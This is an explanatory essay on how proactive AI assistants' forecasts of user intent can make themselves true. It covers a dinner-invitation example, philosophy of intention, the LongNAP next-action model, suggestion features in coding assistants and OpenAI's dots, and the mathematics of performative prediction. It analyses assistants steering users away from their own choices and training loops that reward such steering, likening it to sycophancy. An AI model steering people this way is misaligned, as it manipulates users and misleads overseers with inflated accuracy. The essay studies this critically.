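# When an AI assistant's predictions of what a user wants change what the user wants

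## Forecasts, intentions and predictions that make themselves true

AI assistants on phones and computers increasingly predict what their users want or will do next, then suggest that step, draft it or carry it out. Such a prediction is an *intent forecast*, and an assistant that suggests or acts before anyone asks is a *proactive assistant*. *Proactive Computing* (2026), which proposes a definition for the field, treats a system as incomplete if it predicts a user's future state without deciding whether or how to act. Once the assistant acts, the forecast has changed the situation in which the user chooses, and it may come true partly for that reason.

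Suppose Ruth gets an email from Tom, a former colleague, inviting her to dinner on a Friday. Her assistant, which has access to her mail and calendar, predicts that she will decline because she has declined most evening invitations this year and that Friday is full of meetings. Before she has decided, it drafts a reply under the email, thanking Tom but saying she can't make it this time. Ruth reads the invitation and the draft within a few seconds, hesitates, and sends the reply.

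The obvious way to score the assistant is to compare its forecast with what Ruth did after seeing the draft, and by that measure it was right. But whether it read her correctly depends on her *unprompted choice*, which is what she would have chosen if the assistant had neither shown the forecast nor acted on it. Nobody observes that choice, because Ruth answers Tom's email only once. Four histories are possible, and the score separates them into only two groups.

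| Ruth's unprompted choice | Her reply after seeing the draft | Score | What the draft did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Decline | Hit | Left the outcome as it would have been |
| Accept | Decline | Hit | Turned an acceptance into a refusal |
| Decline | Accept | Miss | Turned a refusal into an acceptance |
| Accept | Accept | Miss | Left the outcome as it would have been |

Suppose a hundred such invitations divide into 60, 20, 5 and 15, in the order of the table. The assistant scores 80 out of 100, but its forecasts match what Ruth would have chosen unprompted only 65 times. An assistant that predicted her well without influencing her could also score 80.

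A *self-fulfilling forecast* comes true at least partly because the assistant showed it or acted on it. A *self-defeating forecast* fails because the assistant showed it or acted on it. *Steering* means moving a user away from the unprompted choice, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore includes the five cases in which Ruth would have declined but accepts because she resents software answering for her.

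However, a forecast can fulfil itself without steering the user. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, draw distinctions about a teacher's expectations of a pupil that also apply to Ruth. If she would have gone to dinner had she not seen the draft, the forecast is *transformative*. If she sends the draft but would otherwise have written her own refusal that evening, the forecast is *operative*, because it led to the refusal but the refusal did not depend on it. If she types her own refusal without looking at the draft, but the draft would have persuaded her to refuse had she wavered, the forecast is only *self-securing*, which King and Mertens do not count as self-fulfilling. Only the transformative forecast steers her. An assistant that mostly saves Ruth from typing refusals she would have written anyway would make many self-fulfilling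 forecasts but do her little harm.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with a parable about a bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, the growing queues alarm others, and the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes behaviour that makes the false idea true. This can happen to a bank because its solvency depends partly on what people expect of it, whereas astronomers' predictions have no effect on the orbit of Halley's comet. Merton adds that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. In a footnote, he calls the opposite case, in which a prediction changes behaviour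 so that it fails, the "suicidal prophecy".

Predictions made by software can make themselves true or false. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. A traffic service that forecasts a clear road, however, sends drivers onto it and fills it up. The paper surveys the field of performative prediction, which has a formal theory of predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict.

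A prediction can fulfil itself without convincing the person it concerns, whereas in Merton's parable people have to believe the rumour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps to cause the default even if the applicant never hears of the score. Likewise, an assistant with permission to answer Ruth's mail could send the refusal itself, and its forecast would come true whatever she thought of it.

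Merton's word "false" also fits Ruth's case awkwardly. An auditor could have opened the bank's books on the Tuesday and shown that the rumour was wrong, but there may be no corresponding fact about Ruth before she decides. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, discusses the same difficulty with police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Instead of settling whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, Biggs asks what would have happened had the police shown restraint. Biggs therefore describes such beliefs as "false or arbitrary", and a belief is arbitrary if a different one would have created a different reality. If Ruth would also have sent an acceptance had the assistant drafted one, its forecast of a refusal was arbitrary. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the causal order and think the belief merely reflected the facts. Ruth meets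 this condition if she presses send thinking that the assistant knows her well.

That mistake is easy to make, because a self-fulfilling prediction removes the usual sign that something has gone wrong. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots from a system in which a bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to each hotspot. More officers record more crime, and after a month the predictions look accurate. The other captain changes which officers cover the hotspots but not how many, so her crime figures fail to match the predictions and she starts looking for the fault. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe the same problem in forecasts of long-term unemployment. If an employment office withholds training from people with high risk scores, the forecasts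 stay accurate "for the wrong reason", whereas the people who made a self-defeating forecast can at least see that it failed. In the invented example of a hundred invitations, the twenty dinners that Ruth would have accepted but declined because of the draft all count as correct predictions by the assistant.

### Wanting, intending and doing

Saying that the assistant predicted what Ruth "wanted" could mean several things. She might like the idea of seeing Tom and also like the idea of spending Friday at home. Those are desires, and having both doesn't commit her to either. Malle and Knobe (2001) observe that people ordinarily distinguish desires from intentions, using *wish*, *hope* and *want* for desires and *decide*, *plan* and *intend* for intentions. In their example, a woman named Lisa wonders whether a man merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to.

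The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes intentions from desires by their role in planning. "We are planning creatures", he writes in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), and intentions are typically parts of plans. He could rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, even knowing that he cannot do both. But he could not rationally *intend* both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that he could carry out. According to the summary of this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), even a predominant desire falls short of an intention, because it need not involve a commitment to act.

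The commitment guides further planning. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He has to work out how to get to the airport, and his other plans limit the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, which leaves a cab or the bus. He also won't normally reconsider the intention unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then, because reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other plans.

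Philosophers dispute parts of this. Some try to reduce intentions to desires plus beliefs about means, others hold that someone who intends to do something has already begun doing it, and a few regard Bratman's demand for consistency as a myth. Ruth's case depends only on the difference between leaning towards an answer and having settled on one, which any of these theories has to allow for.

Engineers use the word "intention" more loosely. *Act2Intention* (2026) offers a benchmark of 72,511 "intentions" and over 700,000 actions across 52 apps, for agents that understand, predict and carry out what phone users want. The software infers an intention from what someone does on the screen. Such inferences may be good evidence of Ruth's habits and even of her desires, but they cannot detect a commitment she has not yet made. Sending the email was an action, but it does not prove that she had made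 a commitment, since she may have pressed the button because it was there.

### Where the user starts from

How much a forecast can influence Ruth depends on her state of mind. If she has already decided to decline because she promised the evening to her sister, a draft refusal saves her a minute, and a draft acceptance would probably just annoy her. But a warm, ready-made acceptance might still lead her to reconsider. Bratman describes events that can prompt a rethink without requiring one, such as reaching the theatre and finding that the tickets are more expensive than expected. There is related research on *nudges*, which are changes in how options are presented that predictably alter behaviour without removing any option or much changing the incentives. Theorists of nudges often assume that people with clear preferences are hard to sway. *Nudgeability* (2021) attributes this claim to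 several scholars, but according to *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd* (2020), only a few empirical studies have tested it. One series found that rearranging small, medium and large cups of sugary drinks had no additional effect on people with strong preferences. That is encouraging for Ruth if she has made up her mind, but it is weak evidence for a general rule.

If she was torn between several live options, it will take much less to move her. Bratman notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. Something other than a reason could tip the balance, such as a draft that takes one tap to send. Because intentions are stable, a push that lasted a few seconds can have a lasting effect without further pressure from the assistant. Once Ruth has settled on declining, she stops considering the dinner and agrees to babysit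 for a neighbour, so by Thursday she has reasons for missing the dinner that did not exist when she read the email.

Or she may have had no view yet for the assistant to detect or override. Perhaps she skimmed the email on a train, and the draft was the first answer she considered. We can still ask what she would have chosen without the draft, but that could depend on something as trivial as whether she read the email before or after supper, and it is probably better described as a probability of accepting than as a hidden answer. A forecast could change that probability a lot without contradicting anything she wanted. Whether helping to construct a preference wrongs someone in the way that overriding one does is a question about autonomy.

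Asking a user which state she is in can itself change what she does. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests in which researchers asked people to state an intention or predict their own behaviour. The questions had a small positive effect on the behaviour, about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.24). In one study the paper cites, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised self-reported exercise rates from 14% to 26% two months later. A pop-up asking Ruth whether she means to go to the dinner may therefore make her more likely to go, though an average across such varied behaviours gives little idea of how much.

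### One refusal or a lasting change

Suppose the draft did lead Ruth to decline an invitation she would otherwise have accepted. Her action changed, but she may still want exactly what she wanted before, and she may regret declining by Friday night. A *preference shift* is a change in what she wants that outlasts the suggestion. The natural way to check for one is to see how she answers a later invitation when the assistant offers no draft. If she declines because evenings out now appeal to her less, her preferences have shifted.

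We can't tell that reason from her behaviour alone. Tom may have stopped inviting her, so she dines out less but wants to as much as ever. Or declining may have become a habit she has never thought about. Research on asking questions has a similar gap, since it can find a lasting change in what people do without making clear what has happened to what they want. Wood and colleagues mention a study that still found effects on behaviour up to twelve months after the questions, but their own analysis gave little support to any of the leading explanations, including the idea that a question brings an existing attitude more readily to mind.

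A forecast can influence a person in four ways, any of which might change what they do or what they prefer. It can make one option easier, as when Ruth can decline with one tap but has to write a reply to accept. It can give her an idea she hadn't had, such as offering lunch instead. It can carry authority as a prediction, so that she takes the draft as evidence of what she will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an initially arbitrary prediction became more accurate over repeated rounds as people adapted their behaviour. Finally, it can change which invitations she sees in future, because Tom gives up on her or because the assistant, after recording another refusal, starts to file dinner invitations where she seldom looks.

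## How an assistant forecasts the next step and acts on it

Before showing a draft refusal under Tom's email, Ruth's assistant had to observe something about her, use it to predict her next step, decide whether to intervene, and choose to draft a reply rather than give a hint or send one. The makers of commercial assistants mostly document the last two steps, but a research system called LongNAP shows more of the first two. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues trained it to predict what people would do next on their phones (*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, 2026).

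### What the software observes

The data came from screenshots that an earlier project had collected from the phones of 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues picked 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for a month. Over four weeks in March and April 2021, these people had their screens on for a total of about 1,800 hours, which produced 1.9 million screenshots.

A tool called NAPsack feeds the screenshots to a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), which writes a short description of each thing the person did, such as clicking the Downloads folder in a sidebar. This produced descriptions of about 360,000 actions, each covering roughly 15 seconds. Nobody asked the participants what they were doing or why. Shaikh and colleagues regard that as a strength, because the record shows what people do rather than what they say they do. But a wish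 or a plan enters the record only if it appears on the screen. The descriptions also contain mistakes. The phone archive had no log of clicks and keystrokes, and on three ten-minute recordings of an author's own computer, descriptions made without such a log scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to ones that people had written, compared with 0.70 for descriptions made with it.

An assistant can predict the next step from relatively little information. The coding assistants Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, predict a programmer's next message mainly from the conversation so far. Before a conversation begins, Claude Code picks an example command from the project's version history, according to Anthropic's documentation. ChatGPT's dots, personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can draw on far more information. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, Keverenge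 (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

### Retrieving, then predicting

LongNAP predicts a user's next 8 actions from the last 16. At 15 seconds per action, it uses the previous four minutes to forecast about two minutes ahead, a much shorter horizon than Ruth's Friday evening.

The assistant forecasts the user's next step in two stages. In the paper's example, a researcher who has been browsing aimlessly gets a notification, checks her email and reads some critical reviews of a paper she has written with colleagues. In the first stage, the model generates a rough guess that she may revise the paper. The software then uses this guess to search a memory of notes that the model generated about her earlier. It might retrieve notes about her habit of putting off writing, her preference for using Slack with collaborators and her tendency to delegate. In the second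 stage, the model uses those notes to revise its guess, from which it generates a list of concrete actions: she will scroll through the dashboard that tracks her experiments, open Slack, and message her coauthors about what remains to be done. The software then adds the revised guess to the memory for later searches.

The design includes a memory because some details appear only once. If a user's calendar shows a meeting at 2 p.m., the forecast should use that immediately, but changing the model's weights takes time and many examples. The memory search and the written guesses both seem to help. On a subset of five users, removing the search lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.32, and removing the written guesses lowered it to 0.30.

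The notes that accumulate in the memory are partly interpretation. "Procrastinates", for example, is a judgment about a person. During training, the software keeps the note that led to the best of four predictions, even if the note explains the behavior incorrectly. Suppose Ruth declined three dinners because of a cold, a late train and a dull host. A note that she avoids evenings out would predict all three refusals, and the assistant would retrieve it when Tom's email arrived. Shaikh and colleagues leave the question of whether the model's written reasoning is accurate to future work.

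### How often the forecasts were right

A second AI model scores each forecast from 0 to 1 by comparing the eight predicted actions with the eight that followed. The researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each user on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP averaged 0.38. The best alternative, a Gemini model given relevant examples from the user's history, averaged 0.27. The model underlying LongNAP scored 0.21 when the researchers trained it only to imitate the recorded actions.

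Shaikh and colleagues count a forecast as well aligned if the judge scores it at least 0.5, and 17.1% of LongNAP's forecasts met that standard. The standard is fairly loose. The judge gave 0.6 to a forecast that the user would open a dashboard and adjust a slider on a chart. The user did open the dashboard, but then clicked into a different part of it and switched to another program. Still, a person might do any of thousands of things next on a phone, so 17.1% is far better than guessing.

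Agreement among the system's forecasts also gives some indication of when they are likely to be right. The researchers drew 20 forecasts for the same moment and measured how much they differed. Even in the tenth of cases where the forecasts agreed most, only 25.9% were well aligned. Some people were much easier to predict than others. Average scores ranged from 0.30 for one user to 0.46 for two others, one of whom used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys.

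These figures are probably a lower bound. The underlying model is a small one from 2025, and the researchers ran out of budget while its scores were still improving. A version of LongNAP trained on ten people and tested on five strangers beat the best alternative by only 13%, which suggests that much of LongNAP's skill comes from long exposure to one person.

### Waiting to see whether the user does it

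The same score is the reward in training. The model makes four attempts at each forecast, the judge compares them with what the user did next, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Shaikh and colleagues write that "we can just wait and see" whether the user does what the model predicted. The method is attractive because every hour of ordinary phone use supplies new behavior to check forecasts against, and nobody has to label anything.

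Using data from 2021 also avoids the problem in Ruth's case. The participants' phone use was recorded years before LongNAP existed, so its forecasts couldn't have influenced what they did, although suggestions from their apps could have. Of the four histories in the table of Ruth's possible replies, only the two in which the draft changed nothing are possible here. The 17.1% may have other problems, but LongNAP didn't inflate it by steering the participants.

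The paper also describes two extensions that remove this protection. The first, powerNAP, records and trains continuously in the background, or overnight. It trains on each new action once, discards the data and never resets its memory, so the model can keep up as the user changes. The second, SleepWalk, passes LongNAP's forecasts to a computer-use agent, which is software that carries them out by clicking and typing. Shaikh and colleagues released versions of both for people to try.

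Running both extensions together would create a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the behaviour it next trains on. Neither would do so alone, because powerNAP learns from the user but doesn't act, while SleepWalk can act but uses a model that has finished learning. Suppose Ruth installs both. The model predicts that she will decline Tom's dinner invitation, and the agent sends the refusal. The recorder captures the screen as the refusal goes out. The judge compares the forecast with the record, finds a near-perfect match and rewards it, and the memory gains another note about how Ruth treats invitations.

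Developers could fix part of this by marking the agent's clicks and leaving them out of the training data. But the refusal would still affect what Ruth does herself. She replies to Tom's disappointed message and arranges to babysit on the Friday. Those actions are correctly recorded as hers, but they result partly from the forecast. The paper's results come from the 2021 recordings, so we can't use them to estimate how strong such a loop would be. Whether this kind of reward would teach a model to steer people, or would only overstate the model's accuracy, depends on details of the training.

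Shaikh and colleagues also worry that a user who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it. They compare the problem to filter bubbles on social media and to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't solve it. If a student would have opened YouTube anyway and the assistant opens it for him, the assistant hasn't changed his choice, but he still isn't writing his essay. Shaikh and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that elicit people's values in order to adjust social media algorithms. That would mean asking users what they care about, which passive recording was meant to make unnecessary. The research on intention questions also suggests that asking may itself slightly change what users do.

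### Deciding whether to intervene

Whether an assistant uses a forecast of the user's next action should depend on how likely the forecast is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a correct suggestion saves the user ten seconds and a wrong one takes a second to ignore. If *p* is the chance that the suggestion is right, showing it saves time on average when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). Now suppose the assistant carries out the step itself, a correct step still saves ten seconds, and a mistake takes a minute to undo. Acting then saves time on average only when 10*p* > 60(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 6/7 (about 86%). If LongNAP's most confident forecasts are right 26% of the time, they would be worth showing but far too unreliable to execute.

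This calculation goes wrong if forecasts lead users to choose what was forecast. A developer will probably estimate *p* from how often users accept the suggestion, which overstates how often it matches what they would have chosen unprompted. The inflated *p* would then seem to justify acting on more forecasts. The calculation also counts only one second lost when a user ignores a suggestion, which is too little if reading it changed the user's mind.

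Some coding assistants have published rules for when to skip a suggestion. Claude Code skips one if the previous response ended in an error, the user is in planning mode, or the account is close to its usage limit. It also skips one if it no longer has a temporary stored copy of the conversation, which reduces the computation needed to generate the prediction. *Followup Suggestions* describes a similar feature in Qwen Code, another coding assistant. Qwen Code waits until the model has taken at least two turns, and it also skips suggestions after errors and in planning mode.

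Qwen Code then filters the model's predictions. A suggestion must be 2 to 12 words long, apart from a few permitted single words such as "commit", and it can't be an evaluation like "looks good" or "thanks". Few users need help typing such replies, but a satisfied user might well type one, so the filter discards some predictions that are likely to be correct and keeps those in which the user asks for something more. The suggestions on the screen are therefore not a representative sample of the model's predictions.

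Claude Code also shows fewer suggestions after a user leaves many in a row unused, along with a notice that using one will bring them back. This helps programmers who find the suggestions distracting, but it makes the *acceptance rate*, the share of shown suggestions that users accept, harder to interpret. If two programmers each see 100 suggestions, and one uses 40 while the other uses 5, the acceptance rate is 22.5%. If Claude Code then shows the second programmer only 20, and he uses 1, the rate rises to 41 out of 120, or 34%, although no forecast has become more accurate. Some users may also accept a suggestion just to get the feature back.

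OpenAI has recently moved one of its products towards letting users decide when to hear from it. ChatGPT Pulse did research overnight and presented it the next morning as visual summaries. It chose topics from past chats, saved memories, ratings of earlier summaries and news, plus email and calendar if the user had connected them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, an undated help page, it might remember that a user loves tomatoes, anticipate that she might want to plant some, and research the best variety for her garden. On the same page, OpenAI now gives 14 days' notice that Pulse is closing. To explain the closure, OpenAI says that proactive features work best when they are personalized, action-oriented and "steerable by the user". It also says that people engaged strongly with tasks after it added them to Pulse, but it gives no figures.

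OpenAI directs people to scheduled tasks in place of Pulse. A user can ask once for daily suggestions based on her chats and emails, and ChatGPT then sends them every morning. Her choice to receive the briefing matters, but ChatGPT still predicts what will interest her each day, so the briefing can get her thinking about tomatoes as easily as one she didn't request.

### From a suggestion to a finished action

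When an assistant intervenes, it can offer a suggestion that the user may ignore, draft something for the user to send, prepare work in the background, or carry out the step. Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code all put a predicted message in the box where the user types, but they differ in what it takes to send it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the Codex version, "composer predictions", on 9 October as a beta for adult Pro subscribers.

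| Coding assistant | On by default? | Key that inserts the suggestion | What sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes, for those in the beta | Tab | A separate step, after the user has had a chance to edit |
| Claude Code | Depends on the session | Tab or right arrow | Enter, once the text is in the box |
| Qwen Code | Yes | Tab or right arrow | Enter, immediately |

Anthropic leaves Claude Code's suggestions off by default in certain sessions, such as those that run through a third-party provider, and gives instructions for switching them off in others. When a suggestion does appear, the user presses one key to accept it and another to send it. A Qwen Code user who sees a faint "run the tests" can press Enter to accept and send it at once. The extra keystroke in Claude Code takes a fraction of a second and gives the user a chance to read, change or delete the text before sending it. If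 Ruth's email program worked like Qwen Code, she could decline Tom's dinner with the same key she normally uses to send her own replies.

Qwen Code also has an experimental setting, off by default, for speculative execution, which starts carrying out the predicted instruction before the user has submitted it. This shortens the user's wait if the forecast is right, but it also gives the predicted instruction a head start over any other the user might give. So the forecast can affect what is convenient even before the user has responded to it.

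An assistant can be proactive without predicting the user's next step. Claude Code has a feature called "You should know", off by default, in which a second agent rereads the conversation during long tasks and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a trade-off that Claude made without pointing it out. The agent shows a short note, and the user can ask for an explanation, dismiss it or mark the point as already known. The note could change what the user does next, but it leaves her to work out her own reply, whereas a predicted message supplies one.

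OpenAI's dots monitor ongoing work, suggest or complete next steps, and ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that without a request, a dot can review connected apps between conversations, but only with read-only access. Since late October, some users' dots have also been able to text them updates.

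When OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, they were available to Pro and some business subscribers, and the version for large organisations was a beta that was off by default. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release was limited because of the computing power dots need and because the company wanted to learn how people used them. By 2 December, dots were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan and on by default for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots can also buy things. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, explains that the user first reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan.

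An approval step like this prevents a dot from spending Ruth's money without her knowledge. It can't establish that she would have bought the thing anyway, because she sees the proposal before she decides, just as she saw the draft to Tom. OpenAI also promotes dots partly on their ability to anticipate what users want. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post, people see the real value of a dot when it delivers work, as if they had finished it themselves, before they have thought to ask. A user who hasn't thought of a task has no view on it for the dot to predict. At most, the dot could predict that the user would have left it undone. Often that won't matter. Hardly anyone would object to the dot in one of OpenAI's examples, which notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and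 starts a refund request once the user approves.

Invitations are harder. When the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it declined a request for him to appear on a radio show that conflicted with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A calendar conflict is a fairly good reason to predict a refusal, and anyone can check it. Ruth's Friday is full of meetings, but Tom's dinner invitation is for after they end, so an assistant that declined for her would be relying on her record of saying no.

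## The mathematics of a forecast that changes its own target

If Ruth's assistant predicts her replies from her past refusals, some of which it drafted, it is learning partly from its own influence. The theory of performative prediction explains whether a model's forecasts settle when developers keep retraining it on such a record, where they settle, and which forecasts score best. Two invented examples about invitations illustrate most of the theory.

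### Public forecasts that stay true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change what people did, and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued against this in a 1954 paper on prices, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper that year on election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the reasoning that the two papers share.

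Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. Suppose an assistant displays the chance that a user will decline an invitation, as a number *q* between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*q*) be the share of users who decline after seeing it. The public forecast comes true if *R*(*q*) = *q*. Because *R*(*q*) is a share, *R*(0) can't be below 0 and *R*(1) can't be above 1. So if *R* has no jumps, *R*(*q*) = *q* for at least one value of *q*. A forecast at that value, called a fixed point, stays true after everyone has seen it.

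The argument holds whether people follow the forecast or rebel against it, as long as a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in behaviour. It proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find one. There may be several, and people may be worse off at a fixed point than they were before anyone made a forecast.

The condition about jumps also matters. If a contrary user accepts whenever the display shows 50% or less and declines whenever it shows more, no number the assistant could display would come true. Real users are probably less contrary, but software often introduces jumps by acting only when a forecast crosses a threshold. If a draft appears under an email only once the assistant is 80% confident, users can behave very differently at 79% and 81%.

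### Risk, stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Developers ordinarily assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, which the model can't alter. The paper replaces that fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, written *D*(θ). θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D*(θ) is the distribution of situations and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For Ruth's assistant, *D*(θ) would describe the invitations that arrive and the replies people send while that version of the assistant is running.

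A loss function scores each forecast against what happened, with lower scores being better. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = the expected loss of θ on data from *D*(θ)

The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its forecasts and the behaviour they have to match. A model can therefore be the best in two senses.

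A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have had a lower loss on the data that this one produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce. Developers can check stability with the data they have, but to check optimality they would need to know how people would have behaved under models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces don't contradict it, even though a better model may exist.

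Suppose 40% of people who receive an invitation would decline it on their own, and 60% would accept. The assistant forecasts the same answer for everyone and drafts it. Half of those who would have chosen otherwise switch to the drafted answer. If the assistant forecasts "decline", the 40% still decline and half of the other 60% join them, so the forecast is right 70% of the time. If it forecasts "accept", it is right 80% of the time.

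Both forecasts are stable. After a month of refusal drafts, 70% of people in the record have declined, so "decline" is the best single guess. After a month of acceptance drafts, "accept" is the best guess. Which forecast persists depends on the data the assistant first learned from. If it first learned from unprompted replies, it will keep forecasting "accept". If it first learned during a busy December, when most people were turning things down, it will keep forecasting "decline", and because that forecast is accurate, no one will have a reason to look for a mistake.

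"Accept" is the optimal forecast here, and it is also what most people wanted. But suppose the refusal draft leads 80% of those who would have accepted to decline, perhaps because they are glad of a polite excuse.

| Forecast and draft | Forecast correct | Forecast matches the unprompted choice | People moved off their unprompted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accept", converting half | 80% | 60% | 20% |
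| "Decline", converting half | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| "Decline", converting 80% | 88% | 40% | 48% |

"Decline" is now the optimal prediction, although most people wanted to accept. It becomes optimal once the refusal draft persuades more than two-thirds of those who wanted to accept to decline instead.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the reversal by splitting performative risk into two parts. The first is the model's loss on current data, which a developer can reduce by *learning*. The second is the change in that loss when deploying the model changes the data, which they call *steering*. If the current data are unprompted replies, "accept" is wrong 40% of the time and "decline" 60%, so learning favours "accept". Deploying "accept" then lowers its error by 20 points, to 20%, while deploying the more persuasive "decline" lowers its error by 48 points, to 12%. In this example, each point that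 steering removes is one person in a hundred who acted differently than they would have without the prediction.

Starting from unprompted replies, retraining alone would settle on "accept" and never find the 88% forecast. A developer who tried both drafts on random groups of users and kept the one with the higher score would find it straight away. Most methods for seeking performative optima similarly require either deploying variations and comparing the results or building a model of how people respond. So a developer who runs an ordinary comparison of two versions may select for steering, even if nobody intended it and retraining alone would not have done so.

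### What retraining settles on

Now suppose the assistant displays the probability that a user will decline, instead of drafting a reply. Without the display, 30% of users decline. When the display shows a probability *q*, the share who decline is 0.3 + 0.5*q*, so 80% would decline if it showed a probability of 1.

The assistant first displays the unprompted rate, 0.3, and 45% of users decline. It retrains and displays 0.45, and 52.5% decline. After the next retraining, 56.25% decline, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. When the display shows 0.6, exactly 60% decline, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but people decline twice as often as they did originally. This is the fixed point that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved must exist. Someone who compared the final forecast with users' replies would find no error. Even if they had kept the earlier forecasts, they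 could easily take the climb from 0.3 to 0.6 for a change in people's tastes.

A common loss for probabilities is the squared error, the average of (outcome − forecast)², where declining counts as 1 and accepting as 0. In this example it equals 0.3 − 0.1*q* for any displayed *q*.

| What the assistant does | Share declining | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.3 but shows nothing | 30% | 0.21 |
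| Shows 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| Shows 0.6, the stable forecast | 60% | 0.24 |
| Shows 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

The stable forecast scores worse than the one the assistant kept to itself, because a 60–40 split is harder to predict than a 70–30 split. Announcing that users will certainly refuse scores best. That forecast is wrong a fifth of the time and is the worst calibrated of the four, but it pushes users to behave more alike, which makes them easier to predict. Some researchers have designed scoring rules to remove this advantage. The advantage depends on the forecast strongly influencing users. If the 0.5 in the formula were 0.2, retraining would settle at 0.375 and the best number to display would be one-third, so the assistant would gain almost nothing by exaggerating.

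Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, as long as

ε < γ/β

The symbol ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If two models differ by some amount, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The paper measures the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of soil, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times how far it moves.

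The other two symbols describe the loss function. Training uses the gradient, or slope, of the loss to decide which way to adjust the parameters and by how much. The *smoothness* β limits how much the gradient can change when the data or the parameters change. The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. The larger γ is, the less a given change in the gradient can shift the lowest point of the loss.

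If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the gradient changes by at most εβ and the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. After *k* rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)*ᵏ* times the starting distance. In the second example, ε is 0.5, and β and γ are both 2 for squared error, so the ratio is one-half, which is why the gap halved each time.

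The condition can't simply be relaxed, because Perdomo and colleagues found cases just outside it in which retraining never settles. They also used real credit data to simulate a bank whose loan applicants alter their records to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the bank's model, but failed to settle when they responded strongly. The first invitation example also falls outside the theorem. Its forecasts jump between "accept" and "decline", and it has two stable points instead of one.

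They also showed that weak influence keeps stable and optimal models close together. The distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how much the loss can change when an outcome changes. In the second example the limit is 0.5, and the actual distance, from 0.6 to 1, is 0.4. With influence that strong, the guarantee isn't very useful, because 0.5 is half the length of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

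### When the influence is strong

According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most work since 2020 has been on finding stable models, because finding optimal ones requires much stricter assumptions. Most of it also assumes that a model's predictions only weakly influence what they predict, which may be wrong for an assistant that writes people's replies for them.

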